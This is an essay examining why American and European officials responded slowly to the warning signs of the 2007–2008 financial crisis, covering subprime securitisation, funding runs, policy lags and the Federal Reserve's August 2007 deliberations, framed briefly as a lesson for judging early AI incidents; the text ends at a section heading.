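# The slow response to the warning signs of 2007 and 2008, and what it suggests about early AI incidents

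## What happened in 2007 and 2008 and how a delay in response is measured

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 began with losses on American home loans and, by the autumn of 2008, threatened banks across the United States and Europe. American house prices peaked in 2006, when borrowers were already falling behind. According to St. Louis Public Radio's chronology of the crisis, RealtyTrac, a firm that markets foreclosed homes, counted 1.2 million foreclosure filings that year, 42 percent more than in 2005. In August 2007 the money markets, where banks and other firms borrow cash for anything from a day to a few months, froze. Governments did not commit public capital to the banking system until the autumn of 2008.

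In 2007 and 2008, central banks lent heavily, cut interest rates and helped to rescue individual firms, while losses kept growing. Officials may have missed the danger, seen it but lacked the power to act, or seen it and preferred to wait. The reason they did not do more matters to anyone who has to judge a warning shot (an early, limited failure that shows a larger danger while there is still time to act). People who oversee AI systems now face such judgements.

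### From one home loan to the money market

In *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York examined a pool of 3,949 subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) worth $881 million. New Century Financial, then the second-largest subprime lender in the country, made the loans in the spring of 2006. The most common kind had a fixed rate for two years, then a rate tied to LIBOR, the rate at which banks lend to one another. On a $225,000 loan, the monthly payment started at $1,566 and would reach about $2,070 by the thirty-first month, even if market rates did not change. A household that at first spent 40 percent of its income on the loan would then spend 53 percent. Ashcraft and Schuermann suggest that lenders probably made such loans because they expected borrowers to refinance before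 the payment rose. Refinancing required a new lender and a house still worth enough to borrow against.

New Century meant to sell the loans. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist there, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, that a good loan had gone from "one that pays" to "one that could be sold". The commission's *The Mortgage Machine* quotes her testimony.

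Until the loans were sold, somebody had to fund them. A warehouse lender might advance $9 million against $10 million of mortgages. The $1 million difference between the value of the collateral and the amount lent is called the haircut, here 10 percent. If the lender grows nervous and wants a haircut of 20 percent, the borrower must find another million at once. New Century failed to meet a call for more collateral on 2 March 2007 and filed for bankruptcy a month later. By the March report to investors, the pool of 3,949 loans had lost 0.02 percent of its value.

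A subsidiary of Goldman Sachs had bought those loans and passed them to a trust, a legal shell that paid for them by selling bonds. The bonds were layered so that losses wiped out the bottom layer before reaching the next one up. About 79 percent of the money came from bonds with the top rating, AAA, and losses had to exceed 20.65 percent of the pool before they touched the principal of those bonds. By August 2007 losses had reached only 0.25 percent, although 7.6 percent of the remaining loans were in foreclosure. Ashcraft and Schuermann projected a lifetime loss of 8.58 percent from past patterns, and 17.16 percent on harsher assumptions. If we ignore the surplus interest that also absorbs losses, the lower figure would wipe out every layer rated A-minus or below, and the higher one would reach the layer just beneath the AAA bonds but not the AAA bonds themselves.

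So the holder of a AAA bond had a fair argument that it was safe, but could not easily prove it to anyone else. That mattered a great deal when the holder depended on borrowed money.

Suppose a vehicle, a company with hardly any staff that exists to hold securities, buys some of these bonds. It pays for them with asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP), short-term debt secured on its assets. The bonds last for years and the paper for days or weeks, so the vehicle must keep finding buyers for new paper to repay the old. Those buyers earn very little for taking a risk. If the paper pays a tenth of a percentage point a year more than a Treasury bill, lending $1 million for thirty days earns about $83 extra. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a tenth of the money costs, on average, $100. It makes more sense for a buyer to keep the cash and buy none of the paper than to spend a week finding out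 which vehicles hold bad loans. Each buyer also knows that the others are making the same calculation, and that a vehicle that cannot refinance has to sell its assets in a hurry, so even a well-run vehicle can fail.

Something similar happened to structured investment vehicles (SIVs), which held long-term securities and funded most of them with short-term debt. According to the inquiry commission's account, quoted by Crane Data, a firm that follows money market funds, 36 SIVs held almost $400 billion just before the crisis, and the turmoil of August 2007 hit them even though most had little exposure to subprime loans. People had trusted SIVs partly because they had come through credit scares since 1988.

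Investment banks relied on a similar form of funding, the repo. The borrower sells a security for cash and promises to buy it back, often the next day. The lender holds the security, so the loan should be safer than an unsecured one. But lenders can raise the haircut, the share of the security's value they won't lend against. With a haircut of 5 percent, a firm with $5 million of its own can hold $100 million of securities. At 10 percent it can hold only $50 million and must sell the other half. When many firms sell at the same time, prices fall, and lenders then ask for larger haircuts. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that repo lenders to mortgage firms grew less willing to accept subprime collateral in early 2007 and shortened their loans, some to a single day. Bear Stearns, a New York investment bank, had moved some of its unsecured borrowing into repo because repo looked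 more dependable. In March 2008 it learned, as the commission put it, that repo could be just as vulnerable to runs.

### Short of cash or short of capital

A bank that cannot pay what it owes today may be in one of two different conditions. If a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, the difference of 5 is its capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything.

| | Assets | Debts | Capital |
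|---|---|---|---|
| Before the losses | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| After a small loss | 97 | 95 | 2 |
| After a larger loss | 93 | 95 | −2 |

With assets of 97 and debts of 95, the bank is solvent. Now suppose that lenders want 30 back this week and the bank has only 5 in cash. It has a liquidity problem because it is sound but cannot raise the money in time. A loan of 25 from the central bank solves this. The bank swaps one debt for another, and its assets still exceed its debts by 2. Without the loan, it must sell assets. If hurried buyers pay only 90 cents on the dollar, it has to sell assets worth 27.8 to raise 25. The loss of 2.8 is more than its capital of 2, so the shortage of cash has made it insolvent.

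With assets of 93, the bank has a solvency problem, and the same loan of 25 doesn't reduce its shortfall. The bank needs 2 in new capital to cover its debts, and 7 to restore the capital it started with. That money may never come back, so a legislature usually decides whether to spend it. It is difficult to tell whether the assets are worth 97 or 93 when hardly anyone is trading them. Much of the argument over 2007 and 2008 is about which row of the table the large banks were in, and when.

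A central bank acts as lender of last resort when it lends to institutions that private lenders will not lend to. The standard objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear the loss. Ashcraft and Schuermann give the example of a homeowner on the edge of foreclosure, who has little reason to fix the roof because the cost of neglect will fall on the investors. A bank that counts on a rescue likewise has less reason to hold spare cash or turn down a risky deal. The objection is strong before a crisis, but during one it has to be weighed against the damage that refusing to lend would do to firms that took no such risks.

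Analysts track strain between banks with the LIBOR–OIS spread, the difference between two interest rates. LIBOR here is the rate on a three-month loan from one bank to another. The OIS rate, from a contract called an overnight index swap, reflects what traders expect overnight loans to cost over the same three months. If LIBOR is 5.5 percent and the OIS rate is 5.4 percent, the spread is a tenth of a percentage point, or ten basis points. The spread widens when banks fear that a borrower may fail within three months, and also when they would rather keep their cash for themselves. The spread alone cannot distinguish between these causes, so it cannot show what a bank's assets are worth.

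### Three kinds of delay

In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), the American economist Milton Friedman split the delay in responding to an economic disturbance into three parts. The recognition lag runs from the need for action to the moment when those in charge see the need. The decision lag runs from that moment to the action. The effect lag runs from the action to its results.

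Friedman had booms and slumps in mind, and he used the division to argue for automatic rules. Unemployment benefits rise in a slump without anybody having to notice it, so their recognition lag is zero. An official with a good forecast could in principle act before the need arises, but Friedman thought forecasters' record ruled that out.

He argued that the decision lag depends on the tool. A central bank can buy securities or change its lending rate quickly. A tax change takes considerably longer, even when officials have settled every detail in advance, because the government still has to print forms and notify taxpayers. Spending programmes are likely to take longest. He suspected that the effect lag runs in the opposite order, with spending working fastest and monetary measures slowest, but he called much of this "highly conjectural" and said that no trustworthy measurements existed.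 In a later paper, excerpted by AIER, an American economic research institute, he added that inertia and politics make officials slow to reverse a policy that has turned out to be wrong, which lengthens the decision lag further.

The effect lag can be much shorter in a banking crisis than in a slump, because an emergency loan reaches the borrower almost at once. Any delay in emergency lending therefore comes from recognizing the problem or deciding to act. If officials did not see the losses, the remedy is fuller disclosure, supervisors with access to the books, and indicators that somebody is obliged to read. If they saw the losses but could not act, more data would not have helped. They needed legal authority in advance, money already set aside, or a rule that triggers the response automatically, as deposit insurance pays out when a bank fails.

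The two lags are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Historians date the need for action afterwards, knowing how things turned out. Recognition is also gradual. An official may see in August that banks are short of cash and only months later suspect that they are short of capital, so the recognition lag is short for one need and long for the other. In March 2008, Ashcraft and Schuermann published loss projections for their pool many times larger than the losses to date. Yet they doubted that subprime lending clearly required new regulation, and suggested giving the market "a chance to self-correct". They were writing in their own names about securities rules, not a bank rescue, but they had projected large losses without concluding that the government needed to act.

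### The events in order

Published chronologies give most of the dates up to the spring of 2008. CNNMoney's *Subprime crisis* (2008) dates HSBC's announcement, and City A.M.'s *The global financial crisis 10 years on* dates the trouble at Bear Stearns's fund and at BNP Paribas. Knowledge at Wharton lists the August bankruptcy and the discount rate cut, and the Council on Foreign Relations lists the September rate cut and the sale of Bear Stearns. The Christian Science Monitor's *Timeline on the Great Recession* covers December 2007 to February 2008.

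- 7 February 2007: HSBC, a London-based bank, announces larger losses than expected on American subprime loans.
- 27 February 2007: Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored buyer of home loans, says it will stop buying the riskiest subprime mortgages.
- 2 April 2007: New Century files for bankruptcy.
- 7 June 2007: Bear Stearns stops withdrawals from one of its funds that had invested in subprime securities.
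- Week of 9 July 2007: Rating agencies downgrade bonds from almost half of the previous year's deals in first-mortgage subprime loans.
- 6 August 2007: American Home Mortgage, another lender, files for bankruptcy.
- 9 August 2007: BNP Paribas, a French bank, stops withdrawals from three funds, and money markets freeze.
- 17 August 2007: The Federal Reserve cuts its discount rate, the price of its direct loans to banks, from 6.25 to 5.75 percent.
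- 14 September 2007: The Bank of England announces emergency support for Northern Rock, a mortgage bank.
- 18 September 2007: The Federal Reserve cuts its main interest rate from 5.25 to 4.75 percent.
- 12 December 2007: The Federal Reserve creates the Term Auction Facility (TAF), which auctions loans to banks.
- 30 January 2008: The Federal Reserve's main rate reaches 3 percent.
- 13 February 2008: President Bush signs an economic stimulus act with tax rebates for households.
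- 14 March 2008: Bear Stearns runs short of cash, and the Federal Reserve then helps JPMorgan Chase to buy it.
- 7 September 2008: The US government takes control of Freddie Mac and its larger sister company, Fannie Mae.
- 15 September 2008: Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, files for bankruptcy.
- 16 September 2008: The Federal Reserve agrees to rescue AIG, an insurer.
- 3 October 2008: Congress enacts the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), worth $700 billion, which the Treasury had proposed in September.
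- 14 October 2008: The Treasury announces that it will use part of that money to buy shares in banks.

### What counts as a response

The delay ends with decisive action, which here means action large enough to deal with the losses across the whole banking system. Nobody in the US government formally proposed such action before September 2008. The rate cuts, the TAF and the sale of Bear Stearns were real responses, but they were not decisive by this standard because none of them put capital into the system as a whole.

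Someone who thinks the banks were mainly short of cash can reject that choice. On their view the TAF was the right kind of measure, and the delay lasted four months rather than fourteen. People who accept the standard can still disagree about when the delay ended. The proposal in September, the law on 3 October and the Treasury's announcement on 14 October that it would buy bank shares are all defensible dates. The case for 14 October is that buying shares adds capital directly, whereas buying troubled assets does so only if the government overpays.

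The same four questions apply to each episode between February 2007 and October 2008. The first is what could be seen at the time, and by whom. A bank supervisor could ask for figures that a newspaper reader could not, and some figures that now look damning came out only later. The second is how officials interpreted what they saw. Minutes and transcripts from the time are better evidence than memoirs, whose writers know how events turned out. The transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, are especially useful because they become public only after about five years. The third is what officials did, and how large their response was compared with the losses. The fourth is what else they could have done with the legal powers, money and votes they had then. This is the hardest to answer from documents, because few people write down options they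 never seriously considered.

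## The claims that subprime losses were contained, February to July 2007

Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the public several times between March and August 2007 that the trouble in subprime lending would not spread far. Money markets froze on 9 August. Both men had good data, and most of the facts they cited were correct, yet they drew the wrong conclusion from them.

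### What Bernanke and Paulson said

On 6 March, Paulson told reporters in Tokyo that some credit problems existed but were "largely contained", according to Floor Daily's *U.S. Treasury Sec. Says Housing Risk Contained* (2007), a report for the flooring trade. HSBC had announced its unexpected subprime losses a month before he spoke, and New Century had failed to meet a call for more collateral four days before.

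The best-known statement came on 28 March, when Bernanke (2007) told Congress's Joint Economic Committee, in prepared testimony titled *The economic outlook*, that the effect of the subprime problems on the broader economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained". He limited the claim to "this juncture" and based it on the still-low delinquency rates for prime mortgages of all kinds and for fixed-rate mortgages to every class of borrower. He also warned that the housing correction could turn out worse than he expected and that subprime problems might aggravate it. He said the Federal Reserve's main worry was still inflation.

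New Century filed for bankruptcy five days later. On 20 April, Paulson said that housing was "at or near the bottom", according to a MarketWatch report quoted in the blog post *Housing Bottom Callers* (Calculated Risk, 2007). The blogger complained that some prominent person had called the bottom in almost every month of the past year.

Bernanke was firmer in May than he had been in March. In *The Subprime Mortgage Market*, a speech he gave in Chicago on 17 May, he said that the Federal Reserve did not expect "significant spillovers" to the rest of the economy "or to the financial system" (Bernanke, 2007). He dropped his March qualification about the present juncture, although more borrowers had fallen behind and a large lender had gone bankrupt since then.

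On 7 June Bear Stearns stopped withdrawals from one of two hedge funds that had invested heavily in subprime securities. Paulson met a small group of reporters on 20 June and said again that housing was at or near the bottom. He declined to discuss the two funds, according to a news report reposted by Calhoon (2007), in *Is the end in sight?*

By the time Bernanke appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 19 July, more than 30 subprime lenders had gone into bankruptcy, according to The New York Sun's *Bernanke Outlines Steps to Protect Consumers*. In the committee's transcript of the hearing, *Federal Reserve's Second Monetary Policy Report for 2007* (2008), Senator Jack Reed pointed out that Bear Stearns now valued its two funds at nearly nothing and that rating agencies had just downgraded hundreds of subprime bonds. He also cited a Merrill Lynch survey of 186 fund managers, in which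 72 percent named credit or default risk as the biggest threat to financial stability.

Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the committee, said he had heard that the problem was "largely isolated and contained" but doubted it. When Shelby questioned him, Bernanke replied that the credit losses were "fairly significant" and that some estimates put them between $50 billion and $100 billion. He had not given this range in his opening statement, and he did not present it as the Federal Reserve's own. Press reports were less careful with the range. Builder's *Bernanke Puts Losses from Subprime Shakeout at $50-$100 Billion* presented it as a Federal Reserve forecast of losses too small to threaten the economy, while CNNMoney's *Bernanke* (2007) reported that losses could exceed $100 billion.

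Paulson still held this view in July. In an interview that month, he asked himself whether he thought the risks were contained and answered "Yes, I do", according to The Financial Express' *Paulson backs strong dollar, plays down housing woes*. He repeated the claim from China on 1 August, as Henn (2007) reported for the radio programme Marketplace in *Tough to calm those subprime jitters*.

### Why the losses looked small

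The Chicago speech contains most of the numbers behind the claim. Americans had about 7.5 million subprime first mortgages, or 14 percent of all first mortgages. The problems were mainly in those with adjustable rates, which made up two-thirds of the subprime total and about 9 percent of all first mortgages. About 11 percent of these were in serious delinquency, meaning that the borrower was at least ninety days behind or in foreclosure, so seriously delinquent adjustable-rate subprime loans were about 1 percent of all first mortgages. In a footnote Bernanke added that the delinquency rate on these loans had also reached about 11 percent in late 2001 and early 2002, and no banking crisis had followed.

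We can use these figures to estimate the losses in dollars. Two-thirds of 7.5 million loans is 5 million, and 11 percent of those is 550,000. The New Century loans that Ashcraft and Schuermann studied averaged about $223,000. If the delinquent loans were the same size on average and lenders recovered half of what borrowers owed, lenders would lose about $61 billion. The estimates Bernanke had in mind may have been calculated differently, but this figure falls within their range.

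A loss of $100 billion was less than 1 percent of annual output, which was about $13 trillion. Bernanke told the senators that when a home's value falls by a dollar, its owner probably spends four to nine cents less. If investors in subprime bonds reacted the same way, a $100 billion loss would cut spending by $4 billion to $9 billion, less than a tenth of 1 percent of output.

Share prices offer a still more comforting comparison, because investors had just absorbed a much larger loss than the one feared from subprime mortgages. On 27 February 2007 the Dow Jones index fell by more than 400 points, or about 3 percent. If all American shares were worth $15 trillion, a rough and probably low figure, a 3 percent fall would have cost their owners $450 billion in a day, more than four times the top of the range for subprime losses. When Representative Ron Paul asked about that day at the March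 hearing, Bernanke answered that officials had found no sign of a breakdown in the markets, apart from a computer problem at the New York Stock Exchange, and had taken no action, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *The Economic Outlook* (2007).

Banks seemed safe too. Most of the troubled lenders did not take federally insured deposits, and in May Bernanke saw "no serious broader spillover to banks". Many banks had sold their mortgages to investors, so the losses would be spread in small amounts across many people. Senator Sherrod Brown, who wanted much faster action for homeowners, accepted in July that this spreading of risk made subprime less of a worry for the economy. Unemployment was 4.5 percent, and by the measures Bernanke thought most reliable, house prices across the country had risen more slowly but had not fallen.

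I find this a respectable argument, apart from what it assumes about the banks.

At the July hearing, Bernanke defended the rules that would replace Basel I, the international capital rules then in force. He said Basel I was no longer adequate for the largest banks, which by then did much more of their business off their balance sheets. If Basel I misjudged how much capital a large bank needed, a bank could satisfy it and still be weak.

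### What the argument left out

In March Bernanke made a claim about financial markets, but the reasons he gave were about whether borrowers were paying. Those reasons would have supported his claim only if lenders knew roughly which firms would bear the losses and those firms could wait while the losses came in, and neither was true.

Nobody had a list of who held the loans and the securities backed by them. Senator Jim Bunning asked in July whether the Federal Reserve could find out what happened to a loan after a bank sold it. Bernanke said that it could follow the first sale, but that once a loan had passed through several hands "we can only make general estimates". Reed raised the related problem of valuing collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by pools of other debts, in this case often subprime bonds. CDOs traded so rarely that their holders valued them by their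 credit ratings. Bernanke said that innovations sometimes came with "bumps". He thought the market would solve the problem, and pointed to traded indices that gave some idea of what the securities were worth.

The two Bear Stearns funds had already shown how subprime losses could spread. Hedge funds of this type buy securities largely with borrowed money. If a fund puts up $10 of its own and borrows $90, a 10 percent fall in the price of its bonds wipes out its own money. Its lenders can then seize the bonds and sell them. Other firms with similar bonds may have to value theirs at the sale price, which could reveal losses across the market. Reed thought that the people handling the collapse of the funds had been extremely reluctant to let this happen. If he was right, the firms closest to these securities suspected that the securities would sell for much less than the value in their accounts,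 which officials could not have learned from an estimate of defaults on home loans.

It matters who bears a loss. In a simplified example, 100 financial firms each have $10 billion of capital and $50 billion of short-term debt, and their losses total $100 billion.

| Who bears the loss | What lenders know | Firms that fail from the loss alone | Debt that lenders refuse to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
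| All 100 firms, $1 billion each | Everything | None | None |
| Five firms, $20 billion each | Which five | Five | $250 billion |
| Five firms, $20 billion each | Only that there are five | Five | Up to $5 trillion |

The loss on the mortgages is the same in each row, but in the last row each firm has a one-in-twenty chance of being insolvent. As with asset-backed commercial paper, the return on a month's loan is far too small to compensate for that risk, so lenders do better to stop lending to all of the firms. The 95 sound firms then have to sell assets to repay their debts.

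The share-price comparison fails for the same reason. Anyone can look up the price of a share, and most shareholders did not buy with short-term loans, so a fall in prices makes them poorer but few of them face a run.

The trigger of a crisis is the event that sets it off, here the losses on subprime loans. The vulnerabilities are existing weaknesses that magnify the shock, such as heavy short-term borrowing and securities that nobody could value quickly. Officials who called the subprime losses "contained" were describing the trigger. That would have been fair if the vulnerabilities had been minor, but the officials' public arguments hardly examined them.

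The officials' mistake was partly that they got the size of the losses wrong. In later testimony to the House Budget Committee, Bernanke put the losses at about $100 billion so far and said they could reach "several multiples of that", according to National Mortgage News' *Bernanke forecasts $100B in subprime losses*. He was now referring to $1 trillion of adjustable-rate subprime loans, a fifth of them delinquent. Losing half the money in those delinquent loans would mean a loss of $100 billion. The two loss rates that Ashcraft and Schuermann projected for their pool, 8.58 and 17.16 percent, would imply losses of about $86 billion and $172 billion on $1 trillion of loans.

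Yet even a loss of $400 billion would have been smaller than the fall in share prices on 27 February. The crisis also caused part of the increase in estimated losses. Bernanke told the House committee that subprime lending had virtually shut down, which reduced the demand for houses. Borrowers who had counted on refinancing before their payments rose could no longer do so, and more of them would default. Any estimate that assumed lending would continue would therefore be too low once lenders stopped.

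### What regulators did instead

The Federal Reserve treated subprime lending mainly as a problem of unfair or careless loans. In June it issued guidance on subprime lending with the other banking agencies, and on 14 June it held a public hearing on abusive practices. In July Bernanke promised new rules by the end of the year and a pilot scheme for inspecting nonbank lenders. These measures might have protected future borrowers, but they would have done little about bonds that investors had already bought with borrowed money.

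Regulators had a way to look at those bonds. Bernanke told Reed that the Federal Reserve and other American and foreign regulators had begun to study how a large group of commercial and investment banks handled a particular kind of business, and gave the financing of company buyouts as an example. In the spring of 2007 the regulators could have asked the same firms, probably without a new law, how many subprime securities they and their off-balance-sheet vehicles held, and how much of the funding for them fell due within a month.

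The answers would have been incomplete, because the review would have missed many hedge funds and foreign investors, and some firms did not know their own position. As late as 8 November 2007, Representative Carolyn Maloney said at a Joint Economic Committee hearing that the chairman of General Motors had just admitted he could not accurately state the subprime exposure of GMAC, a finance company (*The Economic Outlook*, 2008). But if several large firms had told regulators in May that they could not state their exposure, the regulators would have learned something that the delinquency figures could not show.

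### Forecast or reassurance

Officials may say in public that a problem is small because they believe it or because they fear a panic. If the statements about subprime losses were sincere forecasts, officials delayed because they had not yet recognized the danger, but if the statements were only meant to calm people, officials had recognized it and were putting off a decision.

At the March hearing, Maloney mentioned economists who compared subprime lending with the dot-com bubble, and said she hoped that Bernanke would provide "some reassurance" that they were wrong. Share prices fell that day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Fed speaks*. The fall is weak evidence that Bernanke failed to reassure investors about subprime lending, because he also disappointed anyone hoping for a cut in interest rates.

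Still, most of the evidence suggests that Bernanke meant what he said. He gave reasons and named the risks. When Senator Charles Schumer, who chaired the March hearing, pressed him on the housing market, he said that the Federal Reserve was "very uncertain" and offered a "best guess" based on the size of the subprime market. The Federal Reserve also kept its main interest rate at 5.25 percent through July and continued to name inflation as its chief concern, which would have been strange if its policymakers had expected a banking crisis. In July they lowered their growth forecast for 2007 by only about a quarter of a percentage point, mostly because homebuilding was weaker than expected.

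Paulson is harder to read. He used almost the same word in March, July and August, while lenders failed and the Bear Stearns funds collapsed, and the press reports quote no figures from him to support it. His statements look more like reassurance. But a Treasury secretary who says he fears a run may start one, so he had a reason to sound calm whatever he believed. His private papers would be better evidence of his views than his interviews.

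Both men changed their tone in mid-October, two months after the freeze, and described housing as a significant risk to the economy (Henn, 2007, *Changing their subprime tune*). On 8 November Bernanke returned to the Joint Economic Committee, where Schumer reminded him of the March hearing and said, "you'd be the first to admit that the subprime mess has not been contained". Schumer praised the Federal Reserve's prompt response in the summer but worried that no regulator was acting "quickly or boldly enough".

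## The August 2007 funding freeze and the first official response

On Tuesday 7 August 2007 the FOMC met in Washington and left its main interest rate unchanged. By Friday of the following week the Federal Reserve had lent tens of billions of dollars in the overnight market, cut the interest rate on its direct loans to banks and issued a statement that did not mention inflation. Officials reacted to the shortage of cash within hours but were much slower to learn who was short of it and why.

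### The meeting of 7 August

All ten voting members agreed to keep the rate at 5.25 percent. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2007), their "predominant policy concern" was still that inflation would fail to moderate. They had reasons for this, since unemployment was 4.6 percent, the economy had grown at a moderate pace in the first half of the year, and creditworthy companies could borrow about as cheaply as before.

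The committee had also seen the trouble in the mortgage markets. Members knew that subprime securities had become hard to sell, that parts of the ABCP market had worsened sharply in recent weeks, and that shares in financial firms had fallen especially far. William Dudley, who managed the Federal Reserve's market operations, brought charts of subprime delinquencies. The charts, which are in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee August 7, 2007 Presentation Materials*, show that borrowers in the newest group of loans were falling behind faster than earlier borrowers had at the same stage. Members expected markets to recover slowly and accepted that further deterioration might call for a response.

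The transcript of the meeting became public in January 2013. *Days Before Housing Bust, Fed Doubted Need to Act*, a New York Times report (Appelbaum, 2013), quoted William Poole, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, who bet that the upset in financial markets was "not going to change fundamentally what's going on in the real economy". Bernanke rightly asked why about $100 billion of subprime losses had come with a fall of several trillion dollars in the value of financial assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Crisis?* quotes him drawing the same comparison on 31 August, but by then the freeze was three weeks old.

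Appelbaum also wrote, mistakenly, that the committee did not mention housing when it announced its decision. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2007) for that day described the housing correction as "ongoing". Investors took the decision calmly in the end. The Dow Jones index fell by 100 points after the announcement but closed 36 points up (The Washington Times, 2007).

### How investors ran on asset-backed commercial paper

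The worsening that the committee noted was the start of a run, which Schroth, Suarez and Taylor date to July. *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* (Covitz, Liang and Suarez, 2009) reconstructs the run from almost 700,000 sales of new paper by about 350 programmes, the vehicles that issue ABCP. The programmes owed almost $1.2 trillion in mid-2007. Money market funds held much of this paper. Their investors can withdraw at short notice and expect to get back every dollar they put in, so the funds care far more about being repaid on time than about earning a slightly higher return.

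When American Home Mortgage went bankrupt on 6 August, it used a clause that let its commercial paper programme repay late at a rate fixed in advance, which turned out to be well below the market rate. Holders of similar paper learned that they might have to wait for their money. On 9 August, BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds and announced that it could no longer value their American subprime securities. Money market funds were probably even less able to price these securities than a large bank was.

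Investors could find out a programme's type and credit rating but often not what it owned, because some programmes treated their holdings as a business secret. By then the ratings offered little reassurance. In July the rating agency Moody's had published a report on SIVs subtitled "An Oasis of Calm in the Subprime Maelstrom".

Some investors stopped buying, and others bought only paper that fell due sooner. The share of new ABCP with a maturity of less than ten days rose from 66 percent between January and July to 82 percent in August and September. A programme that owes $3 billion and sells the same amount of 30-day paper every day needs buyers for $100 million a day. If buyers will lend for only five days, then within a month it needs buyers for $600 million a day, although its debts and assets have not changed. Investors also have more occasions to wonder whether others will keep lending.

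In calm times a dealer would buy paper that a programme could not sell and find buyers for it later, but in August dealers were short of cash themselves. A programme without buyers had to sell assets or borrow from the bank that had promised to lend to it in an emergency. Banks that expected to have to make these loans held on to their cash and became reluctant to lend to one another, which is how a problem with mortgages reached the market for overnight loans between banks.

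Covitz and colleagues define a run on a programme as beginning in a week when more than a tenth of its paper falls due and it sells none, and ending when it sells some again. In a typical week before August, fewer than 5 percent of programmes were in a run. By the end of September, more than 30 percent were. Earlier in the year, a run had roughly a 20 to 50 percent chance of ending in any given week, but that chance fell below 10 percent in early August and was close to zero by December. The fall in outstanding paper was very uneven.

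| Type of programme | Main support if buyers disappeared | Outstanding in July 2007 | Fall by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-seller, which buys loans and bills from many firms | A credit line from a bank | $525 billion | $56 billion |
| SIV | Sale of its own assets | $84 billion | $70 billion |
| Single-seller mortgage, which holds one lender's loans | The lender that made the loans | $23 billion | $21 billion |
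| All programmes | | Almost $1.2 trillion | $350 billion |

The whole market shrank by $190 billion in August alone, yet only two programmes defaulted that month.

The evidence is mixed on whether this was a panic, which matters for judging the response. Investors were more likely to run on programmes with mortgages or weak support, which suggests judgement. But from the week of 9 August to the end of September, programmes of every kind faced a higher risk of a run than their own features could explain. This extra risk largely disappeared in October. The test cannot distinguish a programme that chose not to sell paper because it thought the interest rate too high from one that found no buyers. Covitz and colleagues answer that the programmes still selling paper paid sharply higher rates. The monthly average rate on overnight ABCP was at most 6 basis points above the Federal Reserve's target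 rate between January and July, and 47 above it in August.

In their results, SIVs and securities arbitrage programmes each held about a quarter of their assets in highly rated mortgage securities. Investors ran on the SIVs but mostly not on the securities arbitrage programmes, which typically had a bank's promise to cover all their paper. Investors were trusting the banks, so the banks stood to lose if that trust was misplaced.

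### Cash from three central banks

On the day BNP Paribas suspended its funds, the European Central Bank (ECB) offered banks as much cash as they wanted at 4 percent, its target rate, and they took €94.8 billion. The Federal Reserve added $24 billion the same day. On 10 August the ECB lent another €61 billion by auction at an average of 4.08 percent. The Federal Reserve added another $19 billion, and the Bank of Japan supplied one trillion yen, about $8.4 billion.

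The response was very fast by the standards of government. It needed no new law and no agreement on what subprime bonds were worth. The Federal Reserve used an ordinary three-day repo, and as far as Dudley could tell, the collateral was mostly tied to mortgages. Central banks routinely do this to hold the overnight rate at its target, and on 9 August the rate had averaged 5.41 percent, above the target of 5.25 percent.

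The cash went to banks and dealers, and officials had to hope that they would pass it on. Some of the banks that needed cash also needed it in dollars, but the ECB was lending euros. Foreign banks sponsored about 40 percent of the ABCP market in the United States, where the debts were in dollars. Early on 10 August, foreign banks were paying about 6 percent for overnight dollars, while American banks were paying about 5.75 percent.

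### The conference call of 10 August

At 8:45 that morning the committee held a conference call, half an hour before the Federal Reserve planned to publish a short statement promising enough cash to keep the overnight rate near its target. The Federal Reserve's twelve-page transcript, *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 10, 2007*, records that Bernanke began by telling the others that no action was under consideration and that the call was meant to inform them.

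Dudley described a commercial paper market that was still working but "at a very tough level of functionality". He saw that as buyers shortened their loans, more paper came due every day, the mechanism that Covitz and colleagues later measured. He also named two lenders whose latest filings had unnerved investors, Washington Mutual and Countrywide.

Thomas Hoenig, president of the Kansas City Fed, asked whether banks were seeing credit lines pulled or other strains that might send them to the Federal Reserve for loans. Dudley knew of none. Timothy Geithner, who headed the New York Fed and was in daily contact with the large banks, said there was no sign that "the major, more diversified institutions" faced any pressure. Some reported that money was flowing to them, as it usually does in a scare, but he added that this could change quickly.

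Poole, who had bet three days earlier that nothing fundamental would change, now wanted the Federal Reserve to do more. He asked if there was any harm in deliberately pushing the overnight rate well below 5.25 percent, and argued for a decisive move rather than one that market participants might think barely sufficient. Bernanke said he was ready to be aggressive but didn't want anyone to think the target had changed.

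The sharpest exchange began with Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed. He supported the statement but wanted to know how it would restrain reckless creditors, and asked twice, "what are we getting in return?" Geithner objected that the statement was a general promise and that attaching conditions would weaken it. He saw no sense in pressing banks to lend to institutions that made them uncomfortable. Bernanke's reply to Fisher has become the best-known part of the transcript. He said that nobody knew what subprime assets were worth because they were not trading, that trading in general had frozen as a result, and that cash would let the market set new prices. He called it "a question of market functioning, not a question of bailing anybody out".

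Both men had a point. Fisher worried about what banks would do after a rescue, and Geithner worried about whether the promise would work that morning. But no one was offering to rescue a particular firm. The Federal Reserve was lending for three days against collateral at about the market rate, so it could have demanded little in exchange except information. Fisher could have asked the banks, in return for a calmer market, to tell supervisors exactly what they had promised to their commercial paper programmes, but nobody proposed this.

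Bernanke described a liquidity problem, and nobody on the call asked whether new prices for subprime assets might leave American banks with a solvency problem instead. Solvency came up only when Dennis Lockhart, president of the Atlanta Fed, asked about Europe and Japan.

### What officials could not know and what they did not ask

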